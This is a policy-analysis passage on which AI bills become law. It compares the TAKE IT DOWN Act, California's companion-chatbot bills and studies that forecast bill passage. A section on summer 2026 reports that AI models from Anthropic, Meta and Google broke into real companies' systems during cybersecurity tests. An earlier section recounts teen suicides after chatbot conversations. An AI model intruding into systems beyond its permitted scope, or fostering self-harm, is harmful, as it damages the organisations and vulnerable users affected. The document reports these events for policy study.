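This first attempt failed even though it had sympathetic victims, a finished text and no opposition in the final Senate vote. Evidently, even a bill with majority support needs someone who controls the agenda to make it a priority.

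Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously again in February. In March, Melania Trump held an event with Berry, Mani and other victims, and the president told Congress he looked forward to signing the bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, then promised a floor vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. The House passed the bill 409 to 2 on April 28, and Trump signed it on May 19.

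A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that the hardest part of passing such bills is getting "priority and floor time", and credited the First Lady with securing both. Cruz's office had a reason to flatter her, but its explanation fits the fact that the House had ignored the same bill a few months earlier.

More than 120 organizations backed the bill, including Meta, Google, TikTok and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, thought companies accepted it partly because it didn't change Section 230, which shields platforms from civil liability for what their users post. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the new removal duty under its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices.

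The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the act doesn't say how its removal duty relates to Section 230, so a platform might still claim immunity. Leaving that question to the courts may have made the bill easier to pass.

The sponsors could also build on a lot of existing law. Nearly every state already had a law on intimate images published without consent, and 30 explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. In 2022 Congress had given victims a right to sue. The new act added federal crimes, with up to two years in prison for publishing images of adults and three for images of minors. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, the act didn't stop victims from suing under state law. The sponsors therefore avoided a major fight over preemption.

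Most objections to the Take It Down Act concerned its requirement that platforms remove reported images. In February 2025, twelve organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned the Senate that the bill could suppress lawful speech. Someone could falsely report a legal image, and the platform would have 48 hours to respond. Deleting the image is the platform's safest choice, because the act protects platforms that remove images in good faith and gives the person who posted the image no way to appeal. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the removal system may cover more content than the criminal ban does.

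Some critics also feared that Trump would use the Federal Trade Commission to threaten his opponents, while House Democrats worried that his administration had left the agency too weak to enforce the act. The criminal ban has stronger legal support, because the highest courts of six states have upheld similar state laws against free-speech challenges. Those laws generally had no removal duty, so the rulings are of little help in judging that part of the act.

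### Two chatbot bills and one governor

Companion chatbots are designed to sustain a personal relationship with their users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had been talking to one for months, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company that ran the chatbot. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. By then, two bills on companion chatbots were moving through California's legislature.

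In September, the legislature passed SB 243, by Steve Padilla, and AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 in the same week. The bills make an unusually good comparison because they had the same events behind them and differed mainly in what they required.

SB 243 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors to take breaks. Companies must also report how often they refer users to crisis services, according to *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). In that announcement, Newsom cited "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech".

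AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, Newsday reported. Newsom supported the bill's aim but wrote that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these tools. His worry was reasonable, because it is hard to show that a general chatbot could never produce a harmful reply. Supporters could answer that a company that can't show this shouldn't offer the product to children.

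Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed Newsom's veto of AB 1064 on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The group sponsored the bill, so it had a stake in that explanation. Newsom's veto message did echo the trade groups' main argument, but he may simply have agreed with it.

AB 1064, the stricter bill, may have helped SB 243, the milder one. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, came to support SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. Common Sense Media and other advocates withdrew their support for SB 243 because amendments had weakened it. One group objected to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers.

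Newsom promised to develop another bill on children and AI in 2026 (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). On September 10, 2026, he signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Bauer-Kahan co-authored the bill, and OpenAI supported it, although TechNet, a trade group that counts OpenAI as a member, had opposed both 2025 bills.

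### Counting the chatbot laws

Only two states passed companion chatbot laws in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) uses a broader definition and counts five, adding New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. Another 14 states had passed such laws by July 1, 2026, by Brennen's count. Most of the 14 were under Republican control, and the child-safety exception in Trump's order may have helped the bills pass there.

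California's SB 1119 and a New York law would raise that number to at least 16. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law on October 28, during her reelection campaign. It bans about a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging secrecy, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) used a narrower definition and listed 12 states on September 1, including the two from 2025.

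Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills this year, in 37 states. Sixteen laws would make the enactment rate about 13%, no better than the rate for AI bills in general, so by that measure the deaths made no visible difference.

But a state usually needs only one law on a subject. If the 16 states that passed chatbot laws are all among the 37 that considered chatbot bills, 43% of the states that considered such bills passed at least one. MultiState's mid-2025 count found much lower shares for AI in insurance (19%) and rent-setting software (4%), although some sessions were still under way then. No comparable event was driving bills on either of those subjects.

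The content of the laws also helps explain why they passed. All 12 laws on Tobey and colleagues' list require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. These duties cost much less than the audits that many frontier model bills would require. All the laws except Hawaii's also exempt chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes.

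### The break-ins of summer 2026

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

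In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. But News From The States wrote late that month that the "dire threats" were unlikely to prompt Congress or Trump to act before the midterms.

The break-ins meet only part of Birkland's definition. They were sudden and rare, and they showed that worse harm was possible. But the immediate victims were companies, not a group of people whom legislators could easily picture or invite to a hearing.

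Congress had not passed a law, though it had drafts to consider. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had introduced it a week before Anthropic's first disclosure, and senators had several other proposals. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, drawing on a summary of Kingdon's book, lists "No single alternative emerges" among the reasons a policy window closes. That describes Congress in September 2026 fairly well. Its members had not agreed on how strict a law should be or how much state law it should override, and they were about to leave for the election.

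| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | SB 243, California | AB 1064, California | Federal frontier model bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Named teenagers | Named teenagers | Named teenagers | Mostly companies |
| Main remedy | Criminal penalties and removal of images | Disclosure and crisis protocols | Ban on chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms | Safety plans, incident reports and, in some bills, audits |
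| Existing law to build on | State and federal laws on intimate images | Consumer protection law | Consumer protection law | State frontier laws, but no federal one |
| Dispute over preemption | Little | None within the state | None within the state | Severe |
| Industry | Broad support | Divided | Mostly opposed | Divided |
| Result | Enacted on the second attempt | Enacted | Vetoed | None enacted by early December 2026 |

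The features in the table tend to occur together, so four cases can't show how much each one matters. The two California bills suggest that a narrow remedy matters, because they had nearly everything else in common. Industry support also differed, but probably in large part because one remedy was narrower.

Identifiable victims may matter most when a bill takes a long time to pass. Berry and Mani spent hours talking to congressional offices and reporters, and nearly 19 months passed between the fake images and the president's signature. Without people like them, the public might have lost interest long before the House voted. Nobody has an equally personal reason to keep reminding Congress about a break-in at a company.

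It is too early to conclude that the 2026 disclosures failed to move bills. Congress took about 17 months to pass an oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and by early December 2026 only four months had passed since Anthropic's first disclosure. Most state legislatures had finished their sessions before July and couldn't respond until 2027. Delay could help a federal bill if the new Congress is more willing to act, or hurt it if another subject dominates the news by then.

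### Events that nobody remembers

These cases probably make events look more powerful than they are. People remember Berry, Mani and Raine partly because laws followed. Other people have surely suffered similar harm without any legislator taking up their case.

Suppose that 100 AI incidents make national news over ten years and that laws follow five of them. A researcher who starts with the five laws will find an event behind each one and may conclude that events reliably produce laws. A researcher who starts with the 100 incidents will find that 95 produced nothing. If 4% of similar subjects without an incident also got a law in those years, the incidents hardly mattered. (These numbers are invented too.)

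A fair test therefore requires listing the events before looking up the outcomes. DeLeo and colleagues did something similar for disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020, including SARS, Ebola and COVID-19. They compared the number of cases in each quarter with how often the diseases appeared in the Congressional Record and *The New York Times*. That part of their study measures attention, not laws, but researchers could use the same order for AI.

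Researchers could take every incident in a public database up to a fixed date and score it on Birkland's criteria without looking at any legislation. For each incident, they would record whether a drafted bill already existed and who controlled the agenda. They would then follow every incident for the same period, say two years, which would have been long enough to capture the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The comparison group would be bills on subjects with no incident, and it would need to include bills that passed, since no single disaster seems to have prompted Colorado's 2024 act or California's SB 53.

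State calendars offer another test of how much an incident's timing matters. An incident in January reaches most legislatures at the start of their sessions, while one in July reaches most of them after they have adjourned. An incident's timing has little to do with its severity. If states in session respond much more often, and the others have not caught up a year later, then an incident's effect depends mainly on when it happens.

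### Are these laws too hasty?

Critics of laws passed after a tragedy argue that legislators write them badly because voting no looks heartless. The TAKE IT DOWN Act supports this argument. Its criminal section covers both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal section mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service says a court could therefore decide that platforms don't have to remove deepfakes, though it also explains how the act's definitions support the opposite reading. New York's 2026 law has similar problems. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

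Legislators had time to fix the gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act's wording, so haste is a poor explanation for it. The bill had a field hearing, passed the Senate twice and took 11 months from introduction to signature. Because support was nearly unanimous, legislators may have seen little reason to read the bill closely.

A quick response can also help whoever has a draft ready, including the companies a law would regulate. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to write chatbot rules that would exempt some of their main products. A legislator under pressure to act within weeks may accept such a draft rather than write one from scratch.

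Passing a law also doesn't prove that legislators learned from the event, as DeLeo and colleagues point out. Oregon's chatbot law requires companies to draw on clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, but most of the other laws on Tobey and colleagues' list set no comparable standard. A company could satisfy many of them with a protocol that does little for a teenager in crisis. Nine of the 12 laws don't take effect until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

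Defenders of acting quickly can reply that waiting often produces no law, because attention fades before legislators finish a better bill. Legislators can also correct a law later, as California did when it followed SB 243 with a stricter law within a year. A legislature that isn't ready to set rules can use the attention to order research instead. The Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, a state law from 2026, commissions a study of chatbot regulation, according to Engine. But by the time the study is finished, nobody may be pressing legislators to act on it.

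## What predicts whether an AI bill passes

The best predictors of whether an AI bill will pass are which legislature it is in and whether a committee has approved it. The evidence on other features, such as the sponsor's party or how narrow the bill is, is much weaker. Much of it comes from small samples or from counts of enacted laws alone, which can't show what helps a bill pass without a comparison to bills that failed.

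### Models of bills in general

Studies of all bills have far more data. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) tested a statistical model on 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015, about 4% of which became law. Nay trained the model on earlier Congresses and tested it on the next one, as a real forecaster would have to.

A forecaster who always predicted failure would have been right about 96% of these bills, so accuracy is a poor measure. Nay's main alternative was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen enacted bill above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that used only the past enactment rate of the bill's chamber scored 0.58.

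| Information given to the model | At introduction | Latest version of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Sponsor, committee, timing and other context | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The scores for the latest versions partly reflect hindsight, because a revised text shows that a bill has made progress. The text of 87% of the bills never changed because nobody took them any further. Nay's model gave the 2010 health care law a 23% chance of passing based on the short, unrelated bill that first carried its number, and a 60% chance based on a late version.

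When a bill was introduced, one of the strongest predictors of passage was whether its sponsor belonged to the chamber's majority party. Bills were also more likely to pass if the sponsor had served more terms. Nay warns that these links aren't necessarily causal. Majority-party members may sponsor more of the bills their leaders already want.

Eidelman and colleagues built a separate model for each state to predict whether a bill would reach the floor, using only what was known at introduction, such as the bill's sponsors, assigned committee and title. On average, the models were 18% more accurate than always guessing the state's more common outcome. The features that mattered most varied widely between states, so a rule learned in one legislature may fail in another. The test was easier than Nay's because the researchers repeatedly held out a tenth of the bills and trained on the rest,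 which probably included bills introduced later than those held out.

### 386 state bills, sorted by theme

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorts 386 state bills into three themes, using a Brookings Institution tracker current to October 20, 2025. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", 44 (38.6%) had passed, compared with 15.5% of bills on "transparency and trust" and a still smaller share of bills on protecting individuals.

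The researchers suspect that governance bills pass more often because they set up institutions and meet little ideological resistance. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure resistance. Most of the gap exists because a smaller share of transparency bills had reached a final outcome, so it is unclear how much of it will last. The tracker listed 80% of the transparency bills as still active, compared with 56% of the governance bills. Among bills with a final outcome, 88% of the governance bills had passed, compared with about 78% of the transparency bills.

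Some of the bills listed as active may already have lapsed, because 27 states don't carry bills over to another year. If all of them were still pending, the transparency bills could have caught up in 2026.

The tracker also covers only some AI bills. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a Vanderbilt database with 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, nearly three times as many as the tracker. The tracker may be missing some laws too. An earlier analysis in the Brookings series found that no bill against nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material had yet become law, but MultiState counted 67 laws on deepfakes for 2025. Such bills seem to belong to the theme on protecting individuals, so missing laws might help explain why that theme has the lowest rate.

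Denford and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find out which states' bills stall. QCA identifies combinations of conditions that regularly occur together with an outcome, whereas a regression estimates how much each factor matters on average. It also allows several different combinations to lead to the same result. The researchers rated every state on six conditions: income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, business environment, the governor's party and how the state votes. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), by the same team, explains that a combination's "coverage" indicates how much of the outcome it accounts for.

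Too few bills had passed for the team to analyze passage directly, so they looked for combinations linked to bills not passing. They found four, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Conditions linked to bills not passing | Explanation offered |
|---|---|
| Weak business environment | Few companies and experts press legislators to act |
| Low-skilled workforce | Legislators have few local experts to consult |
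| High income and Democratic-leaning voters | Powerful technology companies may resist regulation |
| Democratic governor and Republican-leaning voters | Republican legislators may not want to give the governor a victory |

Denford and colleagues label the third explanation as speculation, along with their suggestion that legislators struggle to balance competing interests in transparency bills. The other explanations in the table are no better tested. The article also states as fact that businesses help improve bills in states with strong business environments, but the analysis has no data on who helped draft any bill.

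Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. With only 50 states, at least 14 combinations have no example, and one unusual state can create or eliminate a pattern. Low workforce skills are linked to bills that neither pass nor fail, but high skills are linked to bills remaining active if the state also votes Democratic and has done less to reduce poverty. QCA permits both findings, but a sponsor can learn little from them about whether a skilled workforce improves a bill's chances.

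### 150 federal bills and three laws

In *From Proposals to Enactment* (2025), Khan, Rushdi and Akengin traced 150 AI bills in Congress from 2017 to August 2025. Committees were where 89 of them stalled. Another 26 got no action after introduction, 14 expired and 13 waited on a calendar. One was voted down or otherwise declined, and three passed, none of them on AI safety. (These categories add up to 146, so four bills are unaccounted for.)

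The study reports that 4.23% of the bills reached "any terminal outcome", compared with 6.25% of all bills. Its formula divides the number of passed and declined bills by the total, but that gives 2.67%, or four out of 150. No whole number of bills out of 150 gives 4.23%. Six out of 142 does, so the figure may come from an earlier version of the dataset, but this is a guess. The 2026 position paper *Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation* repeats the 4.23%.

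Even with the correct percentage, the comparison with other bills is weak. Four bills out of 150 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.7% to 6.7%, which includes the 6.25% used for comparison. "Terminal outcome" is also a misleading name, because every bill introduced before January 2025 had either become law or lapsed.

Khan and colleagues also ran a regression to find what predicts stalling, using 12 variables: eight subject categories, the number of sponsors, the lead sponsor's party, the chamber, and whether the sponsors came from both parties. Bills with more sponsors tended to stall more often. The coefficient was 0.81, and a result at least this strong would occur 2.7% of the time if the number of sponsors had no real link to stalling (p = 0.027).

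Testing 12 variables makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. If none of the variables mattered and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.027 or lower would be 28%. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. That gives a threshold of 0.0042 here, and the sponsor result's p-value is well above it.

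The printed p-values very probably don't include this correction, although the study's poster says it was applied. If they did, all 12 original p-values would have to be below 0.07, because the correction multiplies values by up to 12 and the largest printed value is 0.83. The claim of "statistically significant evidence" that more sponsors slow a bill down is therefore unsupported.

The definition of stalling also matters. If stalling means being stuck in committee, as 89 bills were, the comparison group includes the 26 bills that nobody acted on. A bill with many sponsors might then count as stalled because it got further than an ignored one. If stalling covers every bill that was neither passed nor declined, the comparison group has four bills, and only about three of them would have been in the 80% of the data used to fit the model, far too few to estimate 12 effects.

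Nay's much larger study found the opposite, that more cosponsors raised a bill's predicted chance of enactment. His result is the better guide unless AI bills are very different from other bills.

Three passed bills can show that passage is possible but rare, but they are too few to show what caused it. If half of all bills have a given feature, there is a one in four chance that three randomly chosen bills will either all have it or all lack it. With 12 such features, about three would be present in all three passed bills or absent from all three by chance.

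That none of the three enacted bills was about AI safety is also weak evidence that safety bills are less likely to pass. If a hypothetical 20 of the 150 bills had been about safety and had passed at the overall rate of 2%, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that none of them became law.

### Party and the economy

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, a peer-reviewed article by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), uses a National Conference of State Legislatures list of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. It models whether a state adopted an AI law in a given year, using 15 variables.

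States were less likely to adopt an AI bill when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 60% to 65% lower odds of adoption. They suggest that legislators feared voters would see AI policy as support for a technology that destroys jobs.

The pandemic could also explain the unemployment result, since unemployment peaked in 2020, when many legislatures cut their sessions short. The model included a steady trend over time but no adjustment for one unusual year. The inflation result is weaker still because it relies on the national rate, which is the same for every state and took only about half a dozen values over the period. Anything else that changed nationwide in those years could produce the same pattern.

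States with high unemployment also introduced fewer AI bills, so the finding may be of little use in predicting whether an introduced bill will pass. The study's supplement, *State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, models how far bills advanced and again finds a negative link with unemployment. But states with no AI bill get the lowest score on its scale, so this model also fails to separate introducing a bill from passing one.

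States where Democrats controlled the whole government had odds of adopting an AI law about six to nine times higher than other states. This estimate is very imprecise because so few laws were adopted. In the model where states could adopt more than one law, the data were consistent with anything from no effect to a nearly fortyfold increase in the odds. Democratic control was barely related to whether a state introduced AI bills, which suggests it may have helped at a later step. The governor's party by itself made no clear difference.

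Parinandi and colleagues also examined 32 final votes on AI bills. On consumer protection bills, such as limits on biased algorithms, they estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican had an 84% chance. They found no clear party difference on other AI bills, many of which promoted economic development. Both figures are high because bills that reach a final vote usually pass. Party could matter more earlier, when a chair decides which bills to take up.

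Parinandi said on the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025) that the study was "already dated" because its data ended in 2022. Votes on AI grew more partisan over the study period, and by 2022 they divided the parties more than the average vote did.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) argues that cooperation got harder because sponsors found it more difficult to attach AI to a subject on which the parties didn't yet have fixed positions, a tactic available to early sponsors that the article calls "subsystem shopping". It attributes the change to AI bills moving into existing partisan disputes, more coordinated lobbying and sponsors proposing stronger rules.

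The evidence comes from four case studies and a survey of 129 state legislators. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, although they were fairly similar to state legislators overall. All four case studies are about enacted laws, so they can't show whether sponsors of failed bills tried the same tactic.

### Sponsors from both parties

Brennen reported that, by New York University's count, 31% of the state AI laws enacted in 2026 as of July had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32% in 2025. Counting only primary sponsors, the share was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2025. An AI bill can therefore pass without bipartisan sponsors, as more than two-thirds of the new laws did.

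They don't show whether bipartisan sponsors help. That depends on how common such sponsors were among the bills that failed. New York University counted 109 laws by July, about 34 of them with sponsors from both parties. If legislators had introduced 1,000 bills (a round number chosen for the example), the same 34 laws could mean very different things:

| Share of all bills with sponsors from both parties | Pass rate with both parties | Pass rate with one party |
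|---|---|---|
| 15% | 23% | 9% |
| 31% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 7% | 15% |

Bipartisan sponsors appear to help a lot in the first row and make no difference in the second, while in the third bipartisan bills do worse. For a useful count, researchers would also record who sponsored each bill at introduction, because legislators may add their names once a bill looks likely to pass. They would also compare bills within the same state, since bipartisan sponsorship may be more common in states that pass a lot of bills anyway.

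*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, provides better evidence because it includes failed bills. It analyzes 1,419 AI bills introduced across all 50 states from 2017 to 2026, modeling first which bills get a floor vote and then which become law. It identifies referral to a specialist committee as the main barrier to a floor vote, and "cross-party alignment" as the decisive factor in enactment.

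This fits the legislative procedure well, since a chair can stop a bill alone, but a contested bill may later need votes from the other party. The finding's usefulness for forecasting depends on how alignment is measured, because a list of sponsors is available at the start, while agreement in floor votes would nearly restate the outcome. The committee result also calls for caution, because complicated bills may be more likely to go to specialist committees and might have struggled in any committee.

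The sample of 1,419 bills is also small for a ten-year period. MultiState counted 1,561 AI bills in the first months of 2026 alone, so the sample must use a much narrower definition or leave many bills out. In the earlier study of 150 federal bills, those with bipartisan sponsors stalled slightly less often, but the p-value was 0.57, so the result doesn't show whether bipartisan sponsorship makes a difference.

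### Forecasts by language models

Le and colleagues tested language models and simpler rules on 99 AI bills. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that the method predicts correctly. Always predicting failure would be correct for 62% of the bills but would score 50% on this measure.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
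|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 50% |
| Language model with the bill's text | 80% |
| Rule based only on whether the bill is a US federal one | 86% |
| Language model with the text and earlier events | 89% |
| Eight simulated participants who discuss the bill | 96% |

The earlier events were developments before a bill, such as a scandal or a previous proposal. Adding them put the language model three points ahead of the simple rule, a difference of two to four bills out of 99. Nearly two-thirds of the bills had no recorded events, so the whole improvement came from the rest.

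Even that improvement may partly reflect hindsight. The researchers removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the summaries, but they took the events from published analyses. In a check of 50 policies, most of the events they kept came from analyses published after the bill's date. Writers may cover a bill's background more closely if it has passed or looks likely to.

The 96% is harder to interpret because the models were trained after 64% of the bills and may have learned some of those bills' outcomes. Le and colleagues don't treat any of these scores as a fully controlled forecasting test, partly because their records of how they selected bills and models are incomplete.

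A high score on this sample also wouldn't carry over to Congress. Of 1,000 federal AI bills, about 25 would become law at the historical rate of 2.5%. A method that classified 89% of both the passing and the failing bills correctly would pick 22 of those 25, along with 107 bills that failed. Only about 17% of its predicted successes would become law. The rule based on jurisdiction would do even worse, because it treats all federal bills alike.

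Newer language models may well forecast better. The fairest test would be to record their predictions for pending bills, then compare them with the outcomes when the sessions end.

### Grading the predictors

In the table below, "well supported" means large samples that include failed bills show consistent results. "Suggestive" means some evidence favors the predictor, but other explanations remain likely. "Untested" means no study has compared passed and failed bills on that feature, though individual cases may exist.

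| Predictor | Grade | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or legislature | Well supported | State enactment rates range from about 1% to 70% | Doesn't separate bills within one state |
| Committee action | Well supported | Most bills stop before the floor, and those that reach it usually pass | Comes late and may reflect existing support |
| Majority sponsorship | Suggestive | A strong signal in Nay's model of Congress | No study has isolated its effect on AI bills |
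| Sponsors from both parties | Suggestive | The study of 1,419 state bills | Alignment may not mean sponsorship |
| Executive support | Suggestive | Federal bills under a veto threat reached the president about half as often as others got through Congress | Presidents may threaten bills that were already weak |
| Government use | Suggestive | The 38.6% pass rate for governance bills | The theme is broader than government use |
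| Narrowness | Untested | Cases such as California's two chatbot bills | Many narrow bills also stall |

Committee approval strongly predicts that a bill will pass but doesn't guarantee it. The House Science Committee's ten AI bills, for example, waited a long time after approval. Approval also doesn't necessarily cause a bill to pass, since chairs tend to schedule markups for bills that already have the votes.

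The evidence that bills on government use of AI are more likely to pass is weaker than the Brookings figure suggests. For 2025, MultiState counted 22 laws that applied only to government, and the University of Florida counted 223 bills on public-sector governance. Dividing the first by the second gives a passage rate of about 10%, slightly below the rate for all AI bills. The two counts use different definitions, and some of the laws without mandates might also fit the University of Florida's category, in which case including them would raise the rate. Still, these counts don't show the large advantage that governance bills had in the Brookings data.

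A bill can be narrow because it covers one industry or because it imposes few duties, and these may affect its chances of passing quite differently. The bills on insurance and rent-setting software that MultiState followed in 2025 were narrow in subject, and most stalled. Texas's HB 149 covered many uses of AI but passed after legislators removed most of its duties on companies. A fair test would score each bill's introduced text separately on how many companies it covers and how much compliance would cost. Using the final text would bias the result, because legislators often narrow a bill to pass it.

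The predictors also overlap, so a forecaster can't just add up their effects. Members of the majority party chair the committees, and in a state with a trifecta the governor belongs to the same party. A majority-party bill that clears its committee there with the governor's support has several of these advantages at once, and too few comparable AI laws exist so far to tell which of them led to its passage.
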